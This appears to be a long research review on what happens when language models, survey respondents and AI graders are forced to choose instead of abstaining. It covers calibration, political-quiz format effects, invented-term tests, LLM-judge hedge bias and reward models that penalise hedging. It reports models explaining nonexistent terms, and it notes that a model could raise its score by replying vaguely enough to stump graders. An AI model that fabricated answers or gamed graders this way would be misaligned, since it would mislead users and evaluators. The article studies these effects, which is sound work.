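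People sometimes say "don't know" to save themselves effort, which is called satisficing. Models likewise abstained more on problems that needed more steps, but they wrote out their reasoning before choosing, so abstaining saved them little work. Ling and colleagues used another program to read the conclusions in that reasoning. When the final answer was "Unknown", the program found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%. That is too close to an even split to show that models had solved the problem and then discarded the answer.

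Simple sensitivity to format doesn't explain the results well either, because changing the labels, wording and position had small effects. The models probably treated the third option as a sign that some problems couldn't be decided, much as a strongly worded filter leads people to expect difficult questions. They were also somewhat selective, choosing "Unknown" on 85.1% of the undecidable problems. Among instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models, the larger ones overused "Unknown" less.

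### Stated confidence

These experiments mostly measured how often models answered and how often they were wrong. None measured stated confidence on the same questions with and without the option to abstain, which would be the most direct test of whether forcing an answer makes a model overconfident. They still provide some indirect evidence.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. It shouldn't change, because the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the penalty for a wrong one. But it was often far too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, with a calibration error of 0.58. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's calibration error averaged 0.087 across all penalties. The prompts were the same for both sets, so the difference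 came from the questions.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how the models would have scored if a program had made them abstain whenever their stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, all ten models would have scored higher. GPT-5-mini's score, divided by 1 plus the penalty to keep it on a common scale, would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, so its stated confidence could have guided better decisions than the ones it made. But it would still have scored below the 0 it could have earned by declining every question, and much of the gain may have come from answering less.

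Other studies disagree about how closely decisions follow stated confidence. Moon's small models nearly always reported very high confidence, and they answered only about 6 percentage points more often when the reported figure was above the threshold than when it was below. *Causal Evidence* found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the probabilities the models assigned to the options. But stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right less well than those probabilities did. A model can therefore abstain more often when it reports lower confidence, even if the confidence it reports is too high overall.

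The best evidence on forced guesses comes from the second step of Zong and colleagues' experiment, which required an answer from models that had abstained. GPT-5 mini's guesses were mostly wrong, but its reported confidence in them was typically 10 to 40%, with a peak near 30%. Forcing an answer therefore added errors without high reported confidence. The order of the questions may have helped, because reporting 90% confidence right after abstaining would be inconsistent. Llama 3 8B did much worse under the same procedure, with a calibration error of 0.45 across all its answers, including the forced guesses, compared with 0.10 for GPT-5 mini.

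## Do models react to survey formats the way people do?

The prompt experiments mostly used questions with a right answer, while survey researchers mainly studied opinions. Computer scientists have tested whether the survey findings carry over by giving models opinion questionnaires. The format often changes a model's answers a great deal, but not reliably in the ways it changes people's.

### Sixty-two propositions and no neutral reply

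The Political Compass Test is an online quiz that presents 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The only replies allowed are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". The score places a person on two scales, from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four replies.

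When the researchers left that instruction out, five of the ten models, including every version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, picked a reply to at most one proposition. The most compliant model picked one 76% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the answers in which a model hadn't picked a reply. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't have an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides, but only six were refusals. The test doesn't offer a balanced answer as an option, though that is what these models usually gave.

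With "You have to pick one of the four options" added to the prompt, GPT-3.5 picked a reply to at least 80% of the propositions, while GPT-4 still picked almost none. Llama 2 models complied with this instruction but stopped complying when the prompt also included a claim that the user would otherwise lose their job.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model for free text, such as a blog post about each proposition. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice position on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every reversal went from agreeing in the multiple-choice test to disagreeing in free text. That resembles acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Because the free-text prompts also demanded a clear stance, this comparison shows the effect of the reply format, not of forcing a choice. *Acquiescence Bias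 in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that turning questions into yes-or-no form significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish.

Small changes of wording mattered too. Across ten near-identical versions of the question, such as asking for a "view" instead of "thoughts", GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions (37%) and Mistral on 14. Röttger and colleagues call this far more extreme than the instability of human answers, but they didn't give people the same ten versions. In Converse's interviews, about 35% of people changed sides on a typical question, which is close to GPT-3.5's rate, and they had only one chance to contradict themselves while the model had nine. But they also had two years to change their minds, and we wouldn't expect such a small rewording to reverse a person's view on sex outside marriage.

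### A preference for the letter A

Some of this instability comes from how the options are labelled. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. For each question, they recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option's letter.

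All the models were biased in how often they chose "A", and most of those with a few billion parameters or fewer chose it nearly every time. The researchers measured this bias as the probability of choosing "A", averaged over every order of the options, minus the 1/k expected from an unbiased model with k options. For example, a model that gives "A" a 90% probability on every two-option question has a bias of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. On a question about sex, it would appear to be 90% male or 90% female depending on which option was labeled "A". The bias persisted when the researchers moved the letter "A" to other positions in the list, so it differs from people's habit of picking the first option.

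Averaging over the orders cancels the bias. After averaging, models straight out of pretraining split their answers almost evenly on every question. Americans divide about evenly on sex, but very unevenly on whether they have given birth in the past year. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which matched the census best, was closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

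These averaged answers look random, like those of Converse's coin-tossers, but each single answer depends heavily on the option's label. A small model can give "A" a very high probability for reasons unrelated to the question, so the model's internal probability is a poor sign of confidence here, unlike in GPT-4's multiple-choice calibration charts.

### Taking "don't know" off the list

The most direct repeat of the survey experiments is *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, by Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025). It builds on work by Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested models for several human response biases and, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found that the models' biases were generally not human-like. Rupprecht and colleagues gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs.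 They asked each model every question 25 times in each of twelve versions, for a total of 167,400 interviews. One version omitted the "don't know" option.

They expected the models that had chosen "don't know" to move to the middle of the scale, a pattern they call opinion floating. No model did this consistently. Removing the option left the spread of answers exactly the same on 73 to 81% of questions for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B drifted weakly towards the middle.

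The result differs less from human behavior than it seems to. Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-3.5 and Mistral typically gave "don't know" or invalid replies less than 10% of the time in total, so removing the "don't know" option left few answers to redistribute. For the two models that drifted, the rate often exceeded 30%. A model can show floating only if it chooses "don't know" when that option is offered, and the prompt may have discouraged this by telling models to pick an option and reply with only its label.

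The order of the options had a larger effect. All nine models chose the same reply more often when it came last than when it came first, with the difference ranging from 5% more often to about twenty times as often. People show a similar preference when an interviewer reads the options aloud, but in written surveys they tend to favour the first.

On eleven-point scales, every model except the smallest also chose the midpoint significantly more often than any other point. Most people who chose the middle in the British survey by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith turned out to have no opinion, but we can't conclude the same about a model without asking it a follow-up question. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) argues that a middle category is no substitute for an option not to answer, and notes that researchers had not studied how offering that option would affect models' political scores.

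When models do decline to answer, it is often because of the topic. Qwen 2.5 7B gave no usable answer to 91% of the questions about elections, and Rupprecht and colleagues suspect built-in restrictions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with the European Social Survey, found that the two questions people skipped most often were about their left-right political position (14.9%) and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). At least one model refused each of these altogether. People and models may have different reasons, since a person may have no position or want to keep it private, while a model has probably learned in post-training to avoid the subject.

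### Newer models and stronger answers

Larger and newer models give steadier answers, but the format still affects them. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and option order. Changing only the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on scales that run from −10 to 10.

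The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre. To check whether it was a moderate, the researchers counted how many of its answers on economics leaned left. Half did, exactly what a model would get by ignoring the propositions. Yet it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 79% of the time. Taken together, its answers showed no consistent position, which a reader who saw only the final score would have mistaken for moderation.

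Large models can also change how strongly they answer while mostly keeping the same positions. Gemma 3 27B leaned left on 71% of the economic propositions and used the two "strongly" replies on 61%. When the prompt told it to answer as a centrist, the "strongly" replies fell to 21%, but it still leaned left on 64%.

Forcing one answer can also hide uncertainty. The temperature setting controls how often a model departs from its most probable reply. At zero, the model always gives that reply, so it looks consistent. Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature in the four largest models left the total variation in scores about the same. Answers to a fixed prompt varied less, but small changes to the prompt shifted answers more than they did at higher temperatures. A researcher who asks once at temperature zero will see a definite position, even if another wording would have reversed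 it.

It is still disputed whether the left lean in such tests is real. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that it may be an artefact, because a model that prefers to list several perspectives has to fall back on some default when it can't give a balanced answer. In the larger models of the 2026 test, the lean appeared across many separate propositions, so it isn't noise. But those answers were all forced choices, and a consistent default would produce the same pattern.

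### Terms that don't exist

Like the survey question about the Public Affairs Act, some tests for language models ask about things the researchers made up. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for whether models make up content, includes questions about invented species such as "Penapis lusitanica". Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built a much larger test by recombining pieces of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

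They asked some questions that left the matter open ("Does the term 'X' actually exist?") and others that took it for granted ("What does 'X' mean?"). Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed well with human judges on a sample. Across six open models, 16.2% of replies accepted that the invented thing existed when asked directly, and 33.4% explained what it meant. Jung and Gonen also tested other models on smaller sets. These are the shares of replies that went along with the invention:

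| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Named event, work or place: does it exist? | Named event, work or place: what does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

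GPT-OSS rejected or doubted 96% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 55% of them when asked in a separate conversation what they meant. It therefore gave meanings for about half of the terms despite rejecting or doubting those same terms in the other conversation. Ignorance can't fully explain this, since the model could often tell that something was wrong when asked whether a term existed.

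The existence question is the nearest thing here to a no-opinion filter. Among the six open models, asking whether a term exists instead of what it means halved the rate of inventions, a smaller drop than the filter produced in Cincinnati. But this replaces the original question instead of adding an option to decline it, and it didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro with named events, works and places. Jung and Gonen didn't test the obvious remedy of asking for the meaning and adding "or say if you don't recognize it". Such wording changes abstention on factual questions so much that it would probably reduce inventions here too, though it might also make models abstain on real terms. The models that invented least in the main test also tended to abstain more on common, real terms.

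The rates depend on what counts as abstaining. The abstention category includes replies that guessed from the parts of a name, much as people guessed what the Monetary Control Act did, and replies that declined to give a date or place but assumed the thing was real. Even proper abstentions sometimes contained false statements about related subjects, which Jung and Gonen found in eleven of the 64 abstaining replies they checked by hand.

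The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the table is not a reliable guide to the leading models of late 2026. Size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem, because Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as the 8B version. Web search often helps, according to Jung and Gonen, because a search for an invented name finds nothing. It may help less with rare terms that do exist. Models' abstention rates on invented terms correlated at 0.76 with their rates on rare terms and at 0.32 with their rates on common ones.

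### Where the comparison breaks down

A survey format is more like a prompt than a score used in training, because taking a survey changes a person little. Training changes the model, which then carries the habits it learned into later conversations, including those that allow "I don't know". Experiments that compare two versions of a questionnaire can't measure how strong such habits would become. The Mechanical Turk workers, who brought habits from earlier tasks to the survey, are a closer human parallel to a trained model.

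People and models also differ in effort. People may satisfice late in an interview, but a model doesn't get bored, and the user or developer partly decides how much reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-OSS explained invented terms in 55% of its completed replies at low reasoning and 41% at medium. The extra reasoning may have helped, but at medium the model often ran out of space before reaching a final answer, so some of the improvement may come from the missing replies. More reasoning doesn't always help a model imitate people. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that prompts asking for a direct answer reproduced the variety of human survey responses better than prompts asking for reasoning.

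The last difference is that opinion questions have no correct answer. We can check a model's confidence in a birthday against the real date, but if it agrees 60 times out of 100 that the rich pay too much tax, we can only compare that 60% with a poll. A poll splits 60 to 40 because people hold different views, whereas the model's split comes from one system giving different replies. A close match would show that the model predicts the poll well, but not that it has an opinion or how confident it should be in one.

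## What goes wrong when a grader cannot record uncertainty?

A rubric that allows only "pass" and "fail" forces the grader to choose even when either label would be reasonable. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when jelly beans became associated with Easter. The answer key says the 1930s, and a model replied "the early 20th century". The paper's test set counts that reply as correct, but a stricter grader could fail it for being too vague, and neither label would show that the decision was close.

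Suppose 100 people grade the jelly bean reply. Twenty would accept only "pass", 20 would accept only "fail", and 60 think either label is reasonable. The result depends on what those 60 do:

| The 60 who accept both labels | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 50 | 50 |
| All give the benefit of the doubt | 80 | 20 |
| All insist on precision | 20 | 80 |

In every row, 80 people would accept "pass" and 80 would accept "fail". The even split looks like deep disagreement, although 60 of the 100 people would have accepted either label. If 31 of those 60 happened to choose "pass", the reply would pass 51 to 49. A researcher who keeps only the majority label would record it the same way as a reply that all 100 people had passed, and the 49 who chose "fail" would appear to have made a mistake.

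This also affects automated grading. Developers often use a language model as the grader, or "judge", and test it by comparing its labels with people's. A judge that marked the jelly bean reply as a fail would lose a point for a label that 80 of the 100 people would have accepted.

### When both labels are acceptable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this problem rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compares forced choice with letting raters mark every label they find reasonable. The labels a rater marks are called the rater's response set.

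Let β be the probability that a rater who chose "fail" would also have accepted "pass". Everyone who chose "pass" accepts it, so

share accepting "pass" = share choosing "pass" + β × share choosing "fail"

In the first row of the table, 30 of the 50 people who chose "fail" would also have accepted "pass", so β is 0.6 and the formula gives 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80 people who accept "pass". Suppose instead that 50 people accept only "pass" and 50 accept only "fail". The vote is still 50 to 50, but β is zero and only 50 people accept "pass". A rule that passes any reply acceptable to at least 70% of raters should pass the reply in the first group and fail it in the second, but the two groups have identical votes. Raters also make careless mistakes, which are impossible to separate from ambiguity using forced choices alone.

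### Picking the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested how this affects the choice of a judge. They used 11 rating tasks with existing human labels. The tasks included judging whether a summary is fluent or consistent with its source, and whether a comment is toxic. Nine commercial models served as judges and rated the items repeatedly in both formats.

The researchers then ranked the judges by their agreement with people, using several measures. The simplest is the hit rate, the share of items on which the judge's label matches the majority's. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Other measures compare the whole spread of labels, so a 51–49 vote counts differently from a unanimous one. The researchers' own measure compares response sets. For each label, it squares the difference between the share of people who accept the label and the share of the judge's repeated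 ratings that accept it, then averages the results.

A high agreement score is useful only if the judge also does its job well, so the researchers tested the top-ranked judge on two tasks. One was filtering, where the judge should block the same outputs that people would. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of outputs that are toxic. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version of the paper reported 34%, based on five models and a single toxicity task.

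In one example from Guerdan and colleagues, a forced-choice measure picked GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether summaries were fluent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many were. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. In another, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth under forced choice. On some tasks, both methods picked the same judge.

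The rankings change because models resolve ambiguity in different ways. On the fluency task, estimates of β for three judges ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Two judges can therefore find the same labels reasonable but choose different ones, which a forced-choice test will count as a difference in quality.

The 31% figure is the largest gap, and there are two other reasons to be cautious about it. The people had given only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume values of β for them, drawn from the range measured in the models. The researchers also defined good performance on both jobs in terms of response sets, which favors a measure based on response sets. A team that needs the single best label for each item would need a different test. But the example of the 100 raters doesn't depend on either choice, and it shows that forced votes can hide what raters think.

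Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity from the rubric where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and explaining exactly when to use it. Without that explanation, "maybe" could mean either "both labels fit" or "I can't tell", making it as ambiguous as the middle reply in the British survey by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith.

If the rubric can't be made clear enough, the suggested alternative is to ask for response sets. A team with existing forced choices can collect both formats for a small part of the data, estimate β from it, and apply the formula to the rest. With 100 such paired ratings, this worked almost as well as having response sets for everything. A team with only forced choices should compare the full spread of labels instead of the majority label. The best such measure nearly matched response sets until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3, so it may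 be good enough when ambiguity is mild.

Response sets could take raters longer when there are many labels to consider. When the only labels are "yes" and "no", response sets may save time, because a rater who accepts both doesn't have to choose between them. Researchers don't yet know much about how much time response sets add or save.

### Do judges mark down hedges?

A hedged reply is harder to grade under a pass-or-fail rubric because it may be right even though the model says it is unsure. SimpleQA tells its grader to judge only the answer. Lee and colleagues tested whether model judges ignore hedges in practice.

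They took 2,000 answers that people had already marked right or wrong, and had GPT-4o add phrases expressing doubt or confidence. People then checked that the results sounded natural. Five judges graded each version with the answer key in front of them. These are the results for the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had written, of which 844 were correct:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Correct answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
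|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Hedges made four of the five judges reject more answers, both right and wrong, so these judges became stricter but no better at finding errors. GPT-4 Turbo became slightly more lenient. With GPT-4o as the judge, overall accuracy would have appeared to be about 81% for the plain answers and about 64% for the same answers with hedges, when the true figure was 84%.

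Most judges also accepted correct answers less often when the answers included phrases expressing confidence, though the drop was much smaller. They accepted plainly stated answers most often, so they weren't simply rewarding confidence.

Human graders were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%). Nine people graded 100 answers each, with three people for each version. The test was small, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would have been obvious. These people had the answer key, however, so the result may not apply to people who judge an answer without knowing whether it is right.

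Hedges can also change which model wins a comparison. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%. Changing the judge's instructions reduced the bias somewhat but did not remove it.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, got a different result with a newer test. They wrote right and wrong answers to 320 easy questions, each in a plain and a hedged version, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. In a pilot with 80 answers, it accepted 95% of the plain correct answers and 60% of the hedged correct ones. Some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers rewrote the sentences and enlarged the test, the judge accepted over 99% of correct answers in both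 versions.

The choice of hedges may explain part of the difference between the studies. Datta and Baitalik used mild ones such as "I think" and "probably". The earlier test included phrases such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which sound like the start of an abstention, and a judge could fail such a reply for not committing to an answer. Both studies used judges that are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

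When GPT-4o-mini compared two answers side by side, though, a strong preference remained:

| The two answers | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, plain answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie. It declared ties for most pairs of wrong answers but almost never for pairs of correct ones, where a tie was just as appropriate. In this it resembled the people in the British survey who wouldn't choose a printed "don't know". The judge's preference against hedging hardly ever overrode correctness, so it would do little harm to a hedging model whose rival makes more mistakes. But if two models were equally accurate, the one that hedges would lose nearly every comparison. A reward model trained on such comparisons could learn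 the same preference.

### Adding a third outcome

Some rubrics separate declining to answer from answering incorrectly. SimpleQA's grader, for example, marks each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". That distinction is lost if someone later merges the "not attempted" replies into another group or deletes them.

Counting "not attempted" as wrong rewards guessing, and puts GPT-4o about nine points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA. Claude declined far more often, and it leads 44.5% to 38.6% when each model is scored only on the questions it attempted. But under that scoring, a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the rest would get 100%. Publishing separate counts of correct, incorrect and not-attempted questions avoids both problems.

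A "not sure" label describes the grader's doubt instead of the model's. Here too, deleting the doubtful items distorts the results. Suppose graders look at 100 replies from each of two models:

| | Pass | Fail | Not sure | Pass rate without "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% |

Deleting the doubtful replies makes Model B look better than Model A, although Model B has fewer clear passes. Its real pass rate could be anywhere from 50 to 90%, and Model A's from 60 to 80%, depending on how many of the doubtful replies should have passed. A model could therefore improve its score by replying so vaguely that graders can't tell whether it is wrong.

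Deleting doubtful items can also make a judge look better. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of clear items and half of the doubtful ones, its agreement on Model A's replies is 86%. Deleting the doubtful items raises that to 95%, but the judge will still have to grade such items in use.

Numerical scores have a similar problem with ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one and asked 12 judges to score each answer separately. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave both answers the same score in about 42% of pairs. A ten-point scale reduced that to 27%. Scores also changed when the researchers repeated the request, and even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80% of the time.

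How researchers treat ties can matter more than how good the judge is. Girrbach and colleagues describe a judge that ranks 40% of pairs correctly, 10% incorrectly, and ties on the rest:

| Treatment of ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 40% |
| Break at random | 65% |
| Delete | 80% |
| Count as right | 90% |

They broke the judges' ties at random and left out pairs with no clear winner in the reference labels. That is a reasonable way to study how well judges recognize a clear preference, but it can't show what judges do when there isn't one.

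One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, its weighted score is 7.4. This broke most ties and raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points. But the weighted score doesn't record how unsure the judge is, because a judge that splits its probability between 5 and 10 could also produce a 7.4.

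Other methods do record uncertainty. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) replaces the single score with a range that should contain the true rating a chosen share of the time. In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) have the judge argue for each label in turn, then check whether arguing for a different label changes its verdict. For example, the judge might give "pass" a 90% probability after arguing for "pass" and 80% after arguing for "fail". The average is 85%, so the verdict is stable. If the second probability were 20%, the average would be 55%, and the method would probably mark the verdict as uncertain, depending on the cutoff.

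In tests on five datasets, verdicts with low uncertainty were more often accurate. A team could accept those verdicts and send the rest to a person. The drawback is the number of requests. A rubric with n labels needs n requests for the arguments and then n² more, which comes to 30 per item on a five-point scale.

### When forcing a label is reasonable

Forced labels make results easier to compare. If graders can skip items, two graders may mark different sets of replies, and a gap between their pass rates might only reflect what each skipped. With complete data, researchers also don't have to guess how missing items would have been graded.

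Requiring a definite answer also stops graders from using "not sure" to avoid work. Krosnick suspected that survey respondents used "don't know" this way, and a grader paid a fixed fee to read a long proof has an obvious reason to do the same.

These arguments are strongest when one label is right and a careful grader can find it. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built such a test from 900 replies, each labelled as containing an error or not. They chose criteria that experts could check, such as whether a mathematics problem meets a list of requirements, and avoided those that people can't reliably label yes or no, such as whether a summary includes the important points. Fourteen experts spent 90 hours on the labels, which suggests that they would have been tempted by a "not sure" option even though the answers could be found.

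Forced labels can suit more tasks if the rubric has a clear rule for doubtful cases. Without one, each grader has to invent their own. If the rubric said to fail any date less precise than the decade, nearly everyone would fail the jelly bean reply, and the label would mean the same thing no matter who gave it.

Needing a yes-or-no decision doesn't by itself justify forcing the labels. A toxicity filter has to block or allow every comment, but the team running it can collect response sets first and then decide how many raters must find a comment toxic before the filter blocks it. The team can change that number later if it wants a stricter filter. If it had only a majority label for each comment, it would have to ask the raters again.

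## Do reward models teach models to drop their hedges?

When GPT-4o-mini compared two correct answers, it almost always picked the one without a hedge. A reward model with the same preference can also change how another model writes. For this to happen, the reward model has to learn the preference from people's ratings, and its scores then have to change the trained model's wording. There is good evidence that reward models score hedged answers lower, but weaker evidence on where they learn to do so and how much it changes the models trained on their scores.

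### From a lower score to fewer hedges

Training on a reward model doesn't simply maximize the reward. A model could then drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the one they started with. A number called β sets the size of this penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state the standard result for the best possible trade-off:

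new probability of a reply ∝ reference probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the reply's reward and ∝ means "proportional to". At the optimum, moving probability from one reply to another can't improve the training objective. This means r − β × ln(new probability / reference probability) is the same for every reply, and rearranging gives the formula.

For a hedged and a plain version of the same answer, dividing one probability by the other gives

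new odds of hedging = reference odds × exp((r_hedged − r_plain) / β)

Suppose the hedged version scores 1 point lower and β is 0.5. The odds of hedging are then multiplied by e⁻², or about 0.135. A model that hedged half the time had odds of 1 to 1. Its odds are now 0.135 to 1, so it hedges about 12% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of hedging multiplied by | New rate, starting from 50% |
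|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.7% |

Under a fixed penalty, hedges still signal doubt, but plain answers become less reliable. Suppose the reference model hedges 80% of the answers it is unsure of and 20% of those it is sure of. With β at 0.5, these rates fall to 35% and 3%, so a hedge becomes an even better sign of doubt. But the share of unsure answers with no hedge rises from 20% to 65%. If the model is unsure of half its answers, unsure answers rise from 20% to 40% of the plain ones. Plain wording is then a poorer guide to which answers are right, even though the model has made no new errors.

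The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real runs may never reach. The units of reward are also arbitrary. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so a gap of 1 point may be large for one reward model and trivial for another. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

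### The early evidence

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for a preference against hedges in human ratings, reward scores and trained models. The human ratings came from four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. These differences are small, and the compared texts differed in more than their wording, so some of the hedged texts may have lost because their answers were worse.

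The reward model's preference was much clearer. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Each reply was only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", without the answer. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The reward model therefore penalised doubt but did not reward emphasis, since emphatic openings scored 3.21 points below plain ones. The test isolates the effect of wording well, but replies that stop before the answer are unusual inputs for a reward model, and the gaps might be different for complete replies.

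Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after training on human preferences. When a prompt asked them to show how certain they were, the earlier versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the later versions did the reverse. This is consistent with the reward scores, which were 2.68 points higher for emphatic phrases than for hedges. Plain wording scored well above both, but the prompt had asked for some expression of certainty. Without such a request, the models expressed any degree of certainty in only about 5% of answers.

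This fits the idea that preference training removes hedges but doesn't prove it. OpenAI and Meta used their own reward models, not the one Zhou and colleagues tested. The Llama 2 comparison also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it.

Penalizing hedges is enough to make a model sound confident, because readers take plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening of a reply and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People said they would rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and just as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

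In a follow-up game, people learned from feedback when to trust an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant was emphatic about five wrong answers in the first 20 questions, and its wording matched its accuracy for the remaining 30. This group made the right decision on 86% of those later questions. Another group, which had instead seen five correct answers with needless hedges, scored 98%. With 25 people in each group, the exact gap is uncertain, but overconfidence seems to harm people's later decisions more than excessive hedging does.

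### Newer reward models

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested include the OpenAssistant one, so we can compare it with its successors. The table shows how far each model's accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell when the correct answer had a hedge:

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 |
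| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 |

The newer models' accuracy fell more, partly because it started higher. On school mathematics, the OpenAssistant model picked the correct answer about half the time, which is no better than chance.

The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked a wrong answer first. On one dataset of plausible-sounding wrong answers, however, AllenAI's model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the plain version 62.6% of the time.

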